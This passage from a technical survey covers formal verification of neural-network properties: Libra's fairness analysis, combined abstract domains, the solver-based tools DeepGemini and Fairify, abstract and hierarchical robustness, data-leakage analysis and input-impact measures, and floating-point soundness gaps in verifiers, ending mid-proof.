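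The guarantee doesn't cover the cells that Libra sets aside, and it doesn't cover tied scores. Mazzucato and Urban start the backward pass from strict inequalities, which exclude ties, arguing that ties can be broken arbitrarily. A network with a whole region of ties can therefore pass even though the program that uses it is unfair, as in the earlier example with the margin ReLU(age − 0.5).

Libra's percentages can exaggerate the bias in the cells it analysed, because it measures a biased region by the size of a box that encloses it. With one non-sensitive input, as in the credit network, the projected region is an interval and the box fits it exactly. With more inputs, the error can be large. Suppose a network is biased exactly when two non-sensitive inputs, each between 0 and 1, add up to between 0.95 and 1.05. This diagonal stripe covers about 10% of the square, but its smallest enclosing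 box is the whole square, so the estimate is 100%. Cutting the square into four equal cells lowers the estimate to about 50%, so the percentages also depend on how finely Libra splits the inputs.

### Planted bias, queries and large networks

Urban and colleagues tested whether Libra could detect bias they had planted. They used the German credit data, which label loan applicants as good or bad risks, and trained some networks on a version without bias and others on a version with age bias added for large loans. Among large loans, the median estimate of biased inputs was 6.72% for networks trained on the fair version and 23.41% for those trained on the biased one. Because of how Libra measures regions, the comparison is more informative than either figure. The 6.72% also shows that fair training data don't guarantee a fair network, since ordinary training doesn't prevent a network from using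 age.

Another experiment used the COMPAS data on criminal defendants and their assessed risk of reoffending. Each query restricted the inputs to one group and tested whether one input, named as sensitive, affects the output: race for people under 25, age for men, and the number of prior offences for white defendants. The method can test any input this way, including inputs that a risk score might reasonably use, so the user still has to judge whether a dependency is unfair.

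Census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, show how the cost grows. Urban summarised the results with the symbolic domain, explained below, in a 2025 talk:

| Hidden ReLUs | Share analysed, entire input space | Time | Time for a query on 1% of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 61.3% | 10 h 25 min | 4 min |
| 320 | 24.2% | 9 h 42 min | 21 min |
| 1,280 | 0% | over 13 h | 3 h 32 min |

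The network with 320 units took slightly less time than the one with 80 only because Libra left more of its inputs unanalysed. When restricted to 1% of the inputs, Libra analysed all of them, even for the largest network. Over a small region most ReLUs keep one sign, so the total number of ReLUs matters less than the number whose sign is undecided. A bank can therefore get a complete answer about one group of applicants even when Libra cannot fully analyse the network for all applicants.

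### Combining domains

A tighter forward pass leaves fewer ReLUs undecided, so Libra can succeed on larger cells. The 2020 version offered boxes, DeepPoly and the *symbolic* domain, which writes each unit as a linear expression in the inputs and the outputs of earlier undecided ReLUs. Each of these outputs is treated as a fresh variable between 0 and u, where u is the upper end of the ReLU's input range. This preserves the fact that the output is never negative, but loses its connection to the inputs.

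DeepPoly has the opposite weakness. Its lower line y ≥ x keeps the connection between x and y but allows negative values for an output that is never negative. Mazzucato and Urban combine the two in a *reduced product*, which runs several domains side by side and shares their numerical ranges among them. Each unit gets the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound. They also let the product include a domain from the verifier Neurify.

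Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* shows the effect on an example from a collaboration with Airbus. A *surrogate* is a network that replaces a slower or more demanding computation. This one takes an aircraft's weight, the temperature, altitude, speed, wind and runway slope, each scaled to between −1 and 1. It has four hidden layers of three ReLUs each and outputs either "landing" or "go around". The runway length is a constant in the last layer. For a runway length of 2,500, the property is that the network always outputs "landing", so the margin of that class must be positive.

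| Domain | Computed margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | −6171 to 5000 | alarm |
| Symbolic | −6171 to 5000 | alarm |
| DeepPoly | −1425 to 9072 | alarm |
| Product of symbolic and DeepPoly | 670 to 5000 | proof |

Intersecting only the final ranges of the two domains would give −1425 to 5000, which would still raise an alarm. The proof depends on the domains exchanging ranges at every unit. For example, DeepPoly's range for the first hidden unit is −2.90 to 6.14 after the ReLU, and the symbolic domain raises the lower bound to 0. DeepPoly uses these ranges to compute the lines for the next layer, so each correction also tightens the ranges in later layers.

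Mazzucato and Urban also removed a bottleneck in the backward pass. The semantics allows every cell to be checked independently, but the 2020 program ran all the overlap checks for one activation pattern in sequence because the polyhedra library could not send polyhedra between processes. One pattern with many cells could keep a single process busy while the others waited. The new version spreads the checks across processes, repeating the backward run for a pattern where necessary. On the instance they show, this cut the backward time from about 22 minutes to 5.

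### Choosing where to split

The later talks call dependency fairness *global prediction stability*. The Airbus network has this property if its answer never changes when only the altitude varies. With a runway length of 1,864, the answer can change. Urban gives a counterexample in which the slope is −1 and the other four non-sensitive inputs are 1. Running the network by hand gives a braking distance of about 1,656 at the lowest altitude and 1,864.2 at the highest. The second distance exceeds the runway length by 0.2, so the answer changes from "landing" to "go around". Random tests would easily miss such a case.

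The order in which Libra splits the other five inputs affects how many cells it needs. In 2022, Durand, Lemesle, Urban and colleagues proposed a heuristic called ReCIPH, which splits the input with the largest coefficient, in absolute value, in DeepPoly's linear bound on the output. For the Airbus network, the coefficients are −309 for the slope, 293 for the speed and only 17 for the weight, so the slope comes first. Libra then recomputes the bound for each half. The simpler rule splits the input with the widest range, but when every input has the same range, this doesn't show which one affects the output most.

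The table gives the share of the input space that Libra analysed and the time it took.

| Domain and splitting rule | L = 1, U = 2 | L = 0.5, U = 2 | L = 0.5, U = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 46.9%, 0.08 s | 76.9%, 8.88 s | 84.4%, 64.67 s |
| Symbolic | 46.9%, 0.14 s | 89.2%, 5.76 s | 89.9%, 40.90 s |
| DeepPoly, widest range | 68.8%, 0.26 s | 100%, 2.60 s | 100%, 2.65 s |
| DeepPoly, ReCIPH | 87.5%, 0.11 s | 100%, 1.61 s | 100%, 1.63 s |
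| Product, widest range | 90.6%, 0.26 s | 100%, 2.10 s | 100%, 2.10 s |
| Product, ReCIPH | 90.6%, 0.12 s | 100%, 1.61 s | 100%, 1.62 s |

With boxes, tripling U raises coverage by 7.5 percentage points but takes seven times as long. DeepPoly reaches full coverage in under 3 seconds at either setting, so here the precision of the forward pass matters far more than the budget for the backward pass. ReCIPH improves DeepPoly's coverage at L = 1, but once the product is in use, ReCIPH saves only time. These gains come from a network with twelve ReLUs and don't show how much the census results would improve.

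The Airbus network also shows that dividing a region can worsen a DeepPoly bound. On the whole input space, DeepPoly's lower bound on one of the two scores is −1362. Halving the widest input ranges one after another raises it to −1333 and then to −1321, but the next cut lowers it to −2159.

### Two copies of the network and a solver

The derivation keeps one copy of the network and compares regions. *DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses self-composition, as security researchers do for noninterference. It combines a classifier N and a copy N′ into a larger network N ⊕ N′, then uses an existing verifier to check whether the two copies always choose the same class.

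For the credit network, a solver that searches for a disagreement might return the amount 0.6 with the ages 0.7 and 0.8. Anyone can check this answer by running the original network once with each age.

The theorem that justifies this step has the same problem with ties as the non-overlap test. It requires some class to have the strictly highest score in both copies, so a single tie makes a fair network fail. A fixed tie rule solves this too, if both copies use it.

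A counterexample shows that a network is unfair but not how unfair it is. Xie and colleagues therefore also compute a *fairness score*, the fraction of inputs for which changing the sensitive features never changes the class. Their algorithm keeps a queue of regions. If the solver proves a region fair, the region's size counts towards the score. If the solver finds a counterexample or cannot decide, the algorithm halves the region along a non-sensitive feature and puts both halves in the queue. It chooses that feature at random, by its influence on the output, by its influence on the most important hidden unit, or by a random mixture of two such rules. The running score only grows and is always a lower bound on the true score, so the user can stop at any time.

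On the credit network, this procedure would prove the amounts from 0 to 0.5 fair and then keep splitting the rest. Every cell between 0.535 and 0.993, however small, contains a counterexample. After ten rounds of halving, the 469 remaining cells would each contain a counterexample, and the score would be 54.2%, just below the true 54.24%. Libra's backward pass gets the exact answer with three cells because it computes the biased amounts directly.

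Libra's exact backward pass can produce a concrete pair of people. Xie and colleagues argue that Libra can't do this because it over-approximates, but that is true only of the forward pass. For any point in an overlap, such as the amount 0.6, picking one age from an approved polyhedron and another from a denied one gives a pair. Urban's altitude example is such a pair.

With either approach, the number of cases to compare between two runs can grow exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs. If a cell has u undecided ReLUs, the two copies together have 2u, and so up to 4^u combinations of on and off. Libra traces only 2^u cases per class, but with two classes it may still have to check up to 2^u approval polyhedra against 2^u denial polyhedra for overlap. Libra has the advantage of carrying each polyhedron back through the network only once, while a solver can stop at the first disagreement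 and can rule out many combinations at once.

### Other fairness verifiers, 2022 to 2026

*Fairify* (2022) also relies on a solver. It encodes the question for Z3, a general solver for logical and arithmetic constraints. According to its replication package, the user sets a maximum partition size and a time limit and receives a verdict for each partition of the inputs. *Fairify* gives two reasons for preferring a solver to abstract interpretation: a solver accepts arbitrary queries and returns counterexamples. It also states that Libra can't check relaxed versions of the property.

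Relaxed properties expose a limit of the derivation. Suppose that applicants whose amounts differ by at most 0.01 must get the same decision, whatever their ages. If Libra cuts at 0.5, amounts of 0.499 and 0.501 lie in different cells but must be compared, so the cells are no longer independent and the abstraction into cells is no longer exact. A two-copy encoding only needs a separate amount for the second copy and a constraint that the two amounts are close. However, such a query makes sense only for selected regions. On the entire input space, small steps connect any two amounts, so only a network that gives everyone the same answer could pass.

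*FairQuant* (2024) returns to abstraction. It bounds the network with symbolic intervals, divides the inputs more finely where the bounds are inconclusive, and reports the percentage of individuals whose classification is provably fair. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) goes further by measuring how severe the bias is. Its method, HyFair, uses solvers to obtain either a certificate or a counterexample. It then searches randomly around each counterexample for cases where changing only the protected attributes produces as many clearly different outcomes as possible.

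| Tool | How it decides | What it returns for a network that is not fair |
|---|---|---|
| Libra | forward bounds, then exact polyhedra | all biased regions in the analysed cells, with an estimate of their size |
| DeepGemini | two copies and an existing verifier | pairs of inputs, and a lower bound on the fair share |
| Fairify | the solver Z3, one partition at a time | a verdict for each partition, with counterexamples |
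| FairQuant | symbolic intervals with refinement | the percentage of individuals proved fair |
| HyFair | solvers, then random search | counterexamples and the greatest severity found |

Published claims about speed favour the newer tools. Xie and colleagues report that DeepGemini is more efficient and scales better than earlier certifiers on the German credit and COMPAS data. *FairQuant* reports better results than Fairify. It also acknowledges that DeepGemini outperforms Libra, but says it shares Fairify's limitations because it depends on the solver Marabou. These rankings come from the tools' own developers, and the tools don't all do the same work. A solver that stops at one counterexample per region has an easier task than a backward pass that describes every biased input, so a faster time doesn't by itself show that a two-copy encoding is better for a user who wants to know where the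 bias lies.

Researchers have also begun to apply the leading methods for robustness verification to this kind of property. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), which cites DeepGemini, applies branch and bound to properties that relate several runs.

*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out that none of these verifiers makes a network fairer. It moves the guarantee into training, so the finished network comes with a certificate of individual fairness.

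## The method applied to other properties, 2023 to 2026

The fairness derivation treats two classes as either the same or different, divides the inputs into cells after the dependency step, and ends with a yes-or-no answer. Other properties need different choices at these points, but much of the derivation can stay the same.

### Changing class within a group

Local robustness counts every change of class as a failure, so mistaking a cat for a dog is as bad as mistaking it for a truck. Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Perantoni (2024), in *Adversities in Abstract Interpretation*, study a weaker property, *abstract robustness*, which accepts changes inside a chosen group of classes. A closure ρ on sets of classes expresses the grouping. For example, ρ can enlarge both {cat} and {dog} to {cat, dog}, and both {car} and {truck} to {car, truck}. A classifier f is abstractly robust at an input x if

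ρ({f(y)}) = ρ({f(x)}) for every y in the perturbation of x,

where the perturbation is the set of altered versions of x under study. If ρ leaves every set unchanged, this is ordinary robustness.

Only the final comparison differs from the derivation for robustness. The abstraction still keeps the outputs that the network can reach from the region B, and the test is still α(⟦M⟧) ⊆ C, but C now contains all outputs whose class belongs to the group of x. The abstraction remains exact, and an analyser can use the same shapes and transformers as before.

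The larger C, however, is not convex, because it is a union of two regions, one for each animal that can win. Suppose that a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and computes the scores cat = x, dog = −x and car = −0.1. An animal always wins, because the larger of x and −x is at least 0. But neither animal beats the car for every x, so no single margin proves the property. A verifier can split the input at 0 and use a different animal on each half. It can also avoid the split by assuming that the car wins and deriving a contradiction. The car's score would then be at least the average of the two animal scores, but that average is always 0, which exceeds −0.1.

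Abstract robustness has a close relative in computer security. *Abstract non-interference* generalises noninterference by replacing the split into public and secret data with chosen properties. The closure η describes what the output may reveal about the input, the closure ρ describes what an observer can see of the output, and the requirement is

η(x) = η(y) ⇒ ρ(f(x)) = ρ(f(y)) for all x and y.

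Dependency fairness is the special case where η maps each applicant to the set of all applicants who differ from them only in age, and ρ leaves the class unchanged. Abstract robustness is also a special case when the perturbation of x consists of all inputs with the same property as x. Having the same property is transitive, so a perturbation defined by a maximum distance does not meet this condition. For example, the amounts 0 and 0.1 are within 0.1 of each other, and so are 0.1 and 0.2, but 0 and 0.2 are not.

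Giacobazzi and colleagues define perturbations by an abstraction instead of a distance. They also borrow from security the idea of finding the conditions under which a failing program becomes acceptable. For a classifier, this means finding how small the perturbation or how coarse the grouping of output classes must be. If perturbing an image of a cat can change its label to dog but to nothing else, merging those two classes is enough. They tested weakened forms of robustness on state-of-the-art image classifiers.

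### Several levels of safety

A single grouping still gives a yes or a no. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, use several nested groupings, so that one analysis can place a network on a scale from safe through tolerable to unsafe. Their definition has four ingredients:

- X is a box of inputs, which the analyst may first widen to study stronger perturbations.
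- f♯ is a sound analysis that gives an interval for each output score.
- g♯ takes these intervals and returns the *candidates*, meaning the classes that might have the highest score.
- 𝒞 is a family of acceptable sets of classes, together with the set of all classes. For a set Z of candidates, 𝒞(Z) is the smallest set in the family that contains Z.

The network is *abstract safe* on X if 𝒞(g♯(f♯(X))) is not the set of all classes. (The printed definition has ⊆ where it needs strict inclusion, and ⊆ would hold for every network.)

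The algorithm computes the candidates by removing every class whose upper bound is less than or equal to the lower bound of some other class. Two classes whose scores are both exactly 1 therefore remove each other, and if no other class is left, the empty set of candidates passes at every level. Removing a class only when its upper bound is strictly less avoids the problem.

Marzari and colleagues work through a small network with three inputs and five classes. Classes 2, 3 and 5 are safe, class 1 is tolerable and class 4 is unsafe. The first two inputs range over [0, 1]. The table shows the computed scores when the third input ranges over [0.8, 1], and when the analyst widens that range to [0, 1].

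| Class | Status | Third input 0.8 to 1 | Third input 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tolerable | 2.3 to 7.4 | 0.8 to 7.4 |
| 2 | safe | 7.8 to 14.7 | 3.5 to 15.5 |
| 3 | safe | 5.4 to 6.62 | 3.4 to 6.7 |
| 4 | unsafe | −11 to −5.2 | −11 to −0.5 |
| 5 | safe | 7.8 to 17.4 | 3.2 to 18.2 |

On the narrow range, only classes 2 and 5 can win, because the other upper bounds lie below 7.8. The network is therefore safe, although the analysis doesn't determine which of the two classes wins. On the wide range, every class except 4 is a candidate, so the network is only abstract safe. An exact enumeration found that class 1 actually wins in a small part of the wide range.

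Widening the first input by the same amount also lowers the verdict to abstract safe, while widening the second does not change it. Marzari and colleagues conclude that the second input matters less for safety. Interval bounds alone are weak evidence for this ranking, because a lower verdict may come from the analysis rather than the network.

*Coherence*, which Marzari and colleagues take from the 2024 work on abstract robustness, applies the same test to the classes the network actually reaches instead of to the candidates. An abstract safe network is coherent, but a coherent network can fail the abstract test because some candidates are impossible. In the paper's example, however, the two results differ because coherence is checked only for inputs whose two coordinates are equal, while abstract safety is checked on the whole square. The square contains an unsafe input, (0.2808, 0.0508),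 which a coherence check on the whole square would also detect.

Coherence and abstract robustness agree if the groups don't overlap, but otherwise they can differ. In the image experiment below, horses count both as mammals and as land vehicles. The smallest set that contains a horse is {horse}, and the smallest set that contains a cat is the set of mammals. These sets differ, so a change from horse to cat violates the equation for abstract robustness, but it satisfies coherence because both are mammals.

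Marzari and colleagues state that their problem is NP-complete, like ordinary network verification. This is true of deciding whether some input in the box leads to an unacceptable class, since one can check such an input by running the network once. Proving that no such input exists is the complementary problem. The definition itself is much easier to check for a fixed interval analysis, which takes one pass through the network and a few comparisons. The running time becomes exponential when a tool keeps refining its bounds until they determine what the network actually does.

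In one experiment, Marzari and colleagues tested a simulated robot that has to follow a person without colliding. Its network reads depth cameras and outputs a forward and a turning speed. Actions within strict speed limits count as safe, and those within looser limits count as tolerable. The tests covered three situations under three kinds of disturbance.

| Disturbance | Person approaches | Person walks away | Person approaches from behind |
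|---|---|---|---|
| bright patch of 16 × 16 pixels | tolerable | safe | safe |
| noise of up to 0.08 on all inputs | tolerable | tolerable | safe |
| random black pixels in a 32 × 32 patch | unsafe | tolerable | safe |

With the strict limits alone, all three disturbances would count as equally unsafe in the first situation. The hierarchy separates the black pixels, which can lead to a collision, from the other two. The results come from a demonstration on one robot, using a tool with probabilistic guarantees.

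The other experiment uses α,β-CROWN on 50 CIFAR-10 problems, with 100 seconds for each. The finest level requires the exact class, the middle level accepts confusion within categories such as mammals, and the coarsest only separates animals from vehicles.

| Radius ε | Level | Exact class proved | Only the category proved | Unsafe | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | exact class | 46 | – | 4 | 0 |
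| 1/255 | categories | 46 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/255 | animal or vehicle | 46 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/255 | exact class | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
| 2/255 | categories | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 2/255 | animal or vehicle | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

At radius 2/255, the network keeps animals and vehicles apart in 45 of the 50 cases, although the verifier can prove the exact class in only 27. Timeouts fall from 12 to 4, because a coarser question often needs less splitting. The value of the tolerable verdicts depends on the hierarchy, and an analyst who chooses it after seeing the failures can make almost any network look acceptable.

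### Leakage between training and test data

A model's test accuracy is misleading if information from the test data has reached the training data. Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban (2024), in *An Abstract Interpretation-Based Data Leakage Static Analysis*, and Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković (2025), in *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, prove the absence of such leakage, which they define as dependence between the training and test datasets. They analyze the code that prepares the data, so the check can run before anyone trains a model.

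Suppose a file has four rows with the loan amounts 10, 20, 40 and 50. The program divides each amount by the largest, then trains a model on the first two rows and tests it on the last two. The training data are 0.2 and 0.4. If the last amount were 100 instead of 50, they would be 0.1 and 0.2, so a test row influences what the model learns.

As for fairness, the dependency step can discard everything between the input and the result. Here a run becomes a triple of the input file, the training data and the test data. The next step has to differ, because the parallel semantics groups *values* of the input into cells, whereas leakage depends on which *rows* of the file affect which dataset. For a set R of triples, let

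D_train(R) = { r | two runs in R have inputs that differ only in row r, and different training data },

and define D_test(R) in the same way for the test data. Mapping R to the pair (D_train(R), D_test(R)) takes the place of the division into cells. There is no leakage if and only if

D_train(R) ∩ D_test(R) = ∅.

This is an elementwise abstraction, and the property depends only on the pair, so the abstraction is exact for it.

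The overlap test for fairness drops the sensitive inputs, then compares the regions of every pair of classes. The test for leakage compares only two sets of row numbers. In the example, both sets are {1, 2, 3, 4}, because raising any amount enough changes the maximum. If the program splits the file first and scales each half by its own maximum, the sets are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which do not overlap.

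Over-approximation is safe for the same reason as in the fairness test, so an analyser can follow the rows through the code one statement at a time. Selecting some rows keeps only their row numbers, and dividing a column by its maximum makes every entry depend on all rows of that column.

The comparison is symmetric, which is stricter than some users want. Data scientists often scale the test data by the maximum of the training data, as they would scale new data after deployment. In the example, this gives the sets {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, which overlap although no test row affects the model. The comparison also detects only dependence that the code creates. If the file lists the same person in rows 1 and 3, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} still pass.

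Drobnjaković and colleagues implemented their analysis in NBLyzer, a tool for data-science notebooks, and evaluated it on 2,111 notebooks from the competition site Kaggle. They therefore tested it on code written for machine learning, not on trained networks.

### How much an input matters

Knowing that a program uses an input doesn't show whether the input has a small or a large effect. Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024), in *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis*, start from the dependency semantics and replace the yes-or-no property with a number. They define two measures of the impact of an input i on a set R of input-output pairs:

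- Outcomes_i(R) is the largest number of different outputs that can occur when i varies and the other inputs stay fixed.
- Range_i(R) is the largest difference between two outputs that can occur in this way.

The property to verify is { R | Impact_i(R) ≤ k }, where Impact is either measure and k is an upper bound. For a deterministic network whose output is its class, an input is unused exactly when Outcomes_i is at most 1.

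The main example is an alarm that warns pilots about risky landings. It adds the absolute value of the approach angle to the speed and converts the sum into a risk from 0 to 3.

| Angle | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (misaligned) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 (aligned) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Changing the angle at a fixed speed gives two different risks, which can be 3 apart. Changing the speed at a fixed angle gives up to three different risks, but they are at most 2 apart. Speed therefore has more influence by Outcomes, which counts the different risks (3 against 2), while angle has more influence by Range, which measures how far apart they are (3 against 2). Mazzucato and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the user, who knows which kind of influence would be a mistake.

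The result also depends on which output is measured. In the credit network, with an amount of 0.5, the margin falls from about 0.89 at age 0 to 0.07 at age 1. Age therefore has a Range of about 0.82 on the margin, but the class never changes, so Outcomes for the class is 1.

A measure must be monotone to work with over-approximation, meaning that adding pairs to R never lowers it. Outcomes and Range are both monotone, so computing either on a superset of R gives an upper bound on the real impact. The analysis divides the possible outputs into *buckets* and runs backwards from each one to find a superset of the inputs that lead to it. The buckets must cover every output that can occur.

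For the alarm, each risk gets its own bucket. Risk 3 comes from an angle of −4 at any speed, and risks 0, 1 and 2 come from an angle of 1 at speeds 1, 2 and 3. Dropping the angle leaves all three speeds for risk 3 and one speed for each of the others. At most two of these sets share a speed, so the angle has an Outcomes value of 2. Dropping the speed leaves the angle −4 for risk 3 and the angle 1 for the other three, so the speed has a value of 3. This is the overlap test for fairness, except that it counts how many regions meet instead of reporting a possible violation as soon as two do.

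Mazzucato and colleagues demonstrate a prototype on small programs: the landing alarm, a simplified version of the faulty calculation in "Growth in a Time of Debt", a program from an OpenAI keynote and an example from termination analysis. The follow-up *Quantitative Static Timing Analysis* (2024) measures how much each input affects the number of loop iterations, and uses this to certify that code in the cryptographic library S2N-BigNum doesn't leak secrets through its running time. Neither evaluation involves neural networks. A feed-forward network has no loops whose length could vary, so the timing measure would show nothing for it.

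### Small changes in, small changes out

Range bounds the effect of changing an input without considering how large the change was. A function is *Lipschitz continuous* with constant k if the distance between two outputs is at most k times the distance between the inputs. In *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, Campion and colleagues apply this condition to properties of the data instead of the data themselves. Let η be a closure on inputs, ρ a closure on outputs, and δ a distance on each side. Then f is *abstract Lipschitz continuous* with constant k if, for all x and y,

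δ(ρ(f(x)), ρ(f(y))) ≤ k · δ(η(x), η(y)).

One example is a malware detector that counts how often the letter "a", which stands for a malicious pattern, occurs in a file. The closure η discards the order of the bytes, and the input distance is the smallest number of single-byte edits that turn one file into a reordering of the other, so the files "ab" and "ba" are at distance 0. The closure ρ keeps only the interval that contains the count (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on), and the output distance is the difference between the upper ends of the two intervals.

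One edit changes the count by at most 1, which moves the report by at most one interval, so the condition holds with k = 10. No smaller constant works, since adding one "a" to a file with nine of them moves the upper end from 9 to 19. If η kept only the length of the file, no constant would work, because a file of ten "a"s and a file of ten "b"s would be at distance 0, but their counts, 10 and 0, fall in different intervals.

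Inputs with the same property are always at distance 0, so abstract Lipschitz continuity requires their outputs to be at distance 0 too. If the output distance is 0 only between equal elements, abstract Lipschitz continuity therefore implies abstract non-interference for every k. If η and ρ are the same, it also implies partial completeness with a bound of 0, because a set and its enlarged version have the same property.

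Suppose one network has the margin 0.6 − amount, another has the margin 0.01 − 0.02·age, and η drops the age. The condition holds for the margin of the first network with k = 1. It fails for the second with every k, since two applicants with the same amount can have different margins. It also fails for the credit network on amounts up to 0.5, where the network is fair but its margin still changes with age, so continuity of the margin is stronger than fairness. Continuity of the class is too strong to be useful here. The first network is fair, but it gives different classes to amounts just below and just above 0.6, however close together they are, so no constant works.

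Campion and colleagues show that continuity still gives a bound when the property for which it is known differs from the one in a security policy. Suppose that f satisfies the condition for η₁ with constant k, and that replacing any input x by η₂(x) changes it by at most ε, as measured through η₁. If η₂(x) = η₂(y), the outputs for x and y are each within kε of the output at that shared point. They are therefore at most 2kε apart, provided that the output distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. An observer may learn a limited amount about the difference between x and y.

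**Relation to abstract robustness.** When k = 0, inputs at any finite distance must have outputs at distance 0. Suppose η leaves the inputs unchanged and the output distance is 0 only between equal elements. Campion and colleagues prove that continuity with constant 0 is then equivalent to global abstract robustness for *every* radius. "Global" means that the requirement applies around all inputs. Continuity with constant 0 is in general stronger than global abstract robustness for one fixed radius.

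To see the difference, suppose that all inputs lie between 0 and 1 or between 3 and 4, and that a classifier assigns class A to the first group and class B to the second. Inputs within a distance of 1 always have the same class, so the classifier is robust at radius 1. It is not robust at radius 3, because 0 and 3 have different classes, and constant 0 fails for the same reason.

A classifier can be robust around every input and still tell the groups apart only if there is a gap between them. On one connected interval, small steps link any two inputs, as they do for relaxed fairness queries, so robustness around every input forces the same group of classes everywhere. Verifiers therefore prove robustness around selected inputs instead. Continuity with a positive constant lets the output change by at most that constant times the change in the input. This guarantee is weaker than robustness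 and easier for a useful network to satisfy when the output is a score.

Unlike ordinary Lipschitz constants, abstract Lipschitz constants do not in general multiply when one function follows another, so they do not give the same simple, if coarse, bound for a network of many layers. For example, let f double a whole number, let η discard the input, and let ρ keep only whether the output is even. All outputs are even, so f satisfies the abstract Lipschitz condition with constant 0. Let g return its input unchanged, with nothing abstracted on either side, so g satisfies the condition with constant 1. Running f and then g turns 1 into 2 and 2 into 4. The inputs 1 and 2 are at distance 0 under η, but the results are 2 apart, so no constant works for the composition.

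The trouble is that g reacts to detail that the property of f's output leaves out. Campion and colleagues therefore add a side condition, which compares the distance through which g reads its input with the distance that the guarantee for f controls. Writing η′ for the closure on g's input, the condition is

δ(η′(u), η′(v)) ≤ t · δ(ρ(u), ρ(v)) for all u and v,

with some finite constant t. If f has constant k and g has constant k′, the composition then has constant k·t·k′. When the two closures are the same, t is 1 and the constants multiply as usual. In the example, the left side is 2 for u = 2 and v = 4 and the right side is 0, so no t exists.

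The rule for branches also requires a bound on how much joining two results can increase the distance. Suppose one branch of a program always produces {0}, and the other produces nothing from a first set of inputs and {10} from a second. The second branch's result grows by one number, but the interval around the combined results grows by ten, from [0, 0] to [0, 10]. A bound exists, for example, when the closure works on each value separately, as it does for signs. Loops require either a limit on the number of iterations or a distance that behaves well in the limit.

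Campion and colleagues use these conditions to derive proof rules that follow a program's structure, and they prove the rules sound. The rules are not complete, and the constants they produce can be larger than necessary. The evidence consists of proofs and small worked examples on programs, with no measurements on neural networks.

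## Checking that the transformers and the code are sound, 2018 to 2026

Most of the guarantees so far are theorems, proved by hand, about networks that compute with real numbers. For a bank to rely on a fairness certificate, the deployed program also has to behave like the network in the theorem, every abstract transformer has to be correct, and the verifier's code has to apply those transformers as written.

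### Rounding and the deployed network

Computers store most real numbers approximately and round after each operation. Take the fair network with the margin 0.6 − amount, and suppose that it computes this margin in a roundabout way:

```
total  = amount + age
margin = (0.6 - total) + age
```

With real numbers, age cancels out. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, an applicant with amount 0.6 and age 0 gets a margin of exactly 0, which means approval. At age 0.5 the total rounds up slightly, the margin is about −10⁻¹⁶, and the program denies the request. A correct proof of fairness for the real-number network does not cover this program. The order of the additions also matters, since (0.6 + age) − total gives exactly 0 for both applicants. That order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, and it can change from run to run on parallel hardware.

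Numerical errors can defeat a verifier. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard constructed images on which a network's actual behaviour contradicts a verifier's guarantee. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity report in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that a 2021 study exploited numerical errors in the optimisation solver that some verifiers call.

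Verifiers based on bound propagation, such as DeepPoly, account for their own rounding errors by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues prove that this range may still not contain the output of the deployed network. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. An interval analysis that adds in the second order does no rounding and returns [1, 1], which contains the true sum, but a network that adds in the first order returns 0.

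Interval analysis covers the deployed output if it uses the same order, precision and rounding as the deployed network. To test what happens when these differ, Szász and colleagues built digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. Most of these were about 98% accurate in some environments and almost always wrong in others. All ten verifier configurations tested missed the dependence on precision and a dependence on a rare order of additions, although none of the eight test environments used that order. An attacker would have to plant the units that cause this behaviour. In an ordinary trained network, rounding mainly matters for inputs whose margin is close to 0.

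Covering every possible order of addition takes a lot of computation. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, as a closely related problem is. A classical bound from numerical analysis avoids the search. Barring overflow and underflow, the rounding error of a weighted sum of n products is at most nu/(1 − nu) times the total of their absolute values, in any order, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit and 2⁻¹¹ for 16-bit numbers. An analyser could widen every unit's range by this amount. For 1,000 products whose absolute values total 100, the bound is about 0.006 in 32-bit arithmetic. If the hardware also accumulates the sum in 16 bits, it is about 95, and the range becomes too wide to be useful.

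A robustness proof still holds with a small allowance if the margin stays above that allowance. A fairness proof can't hold everywhere with one, because the margin of a two-class network passes through 0 wherever the class changes. With an allowance of 0.006, the network with the margin 0.6 − amount could give either class to amounts from 0.594 to 0.606. The regions for approval and denial overlap there, so the certificate has to leave out that range. The first example shows that rounding can make a program unfair at 0.6, so leaving out the range is not only a precaution.

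Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, where one can bound the rounding error. The verifier then has to analyse the converted network, because a proof about the original may not hold for it.

### Proving one transformer correct

Even with exact arithmetic, an analysis is only as good as its transformers. Each one has to satisfy F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F♯(z)) for every abstract value z. For DeepPoly's treatment of an unstable ReLU with the lower line 0, the part that needs proof is that, whenever l < 0 < u and l ≤ x ≤ u,

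0 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

The left inequality is immediate. The right one has two cases.

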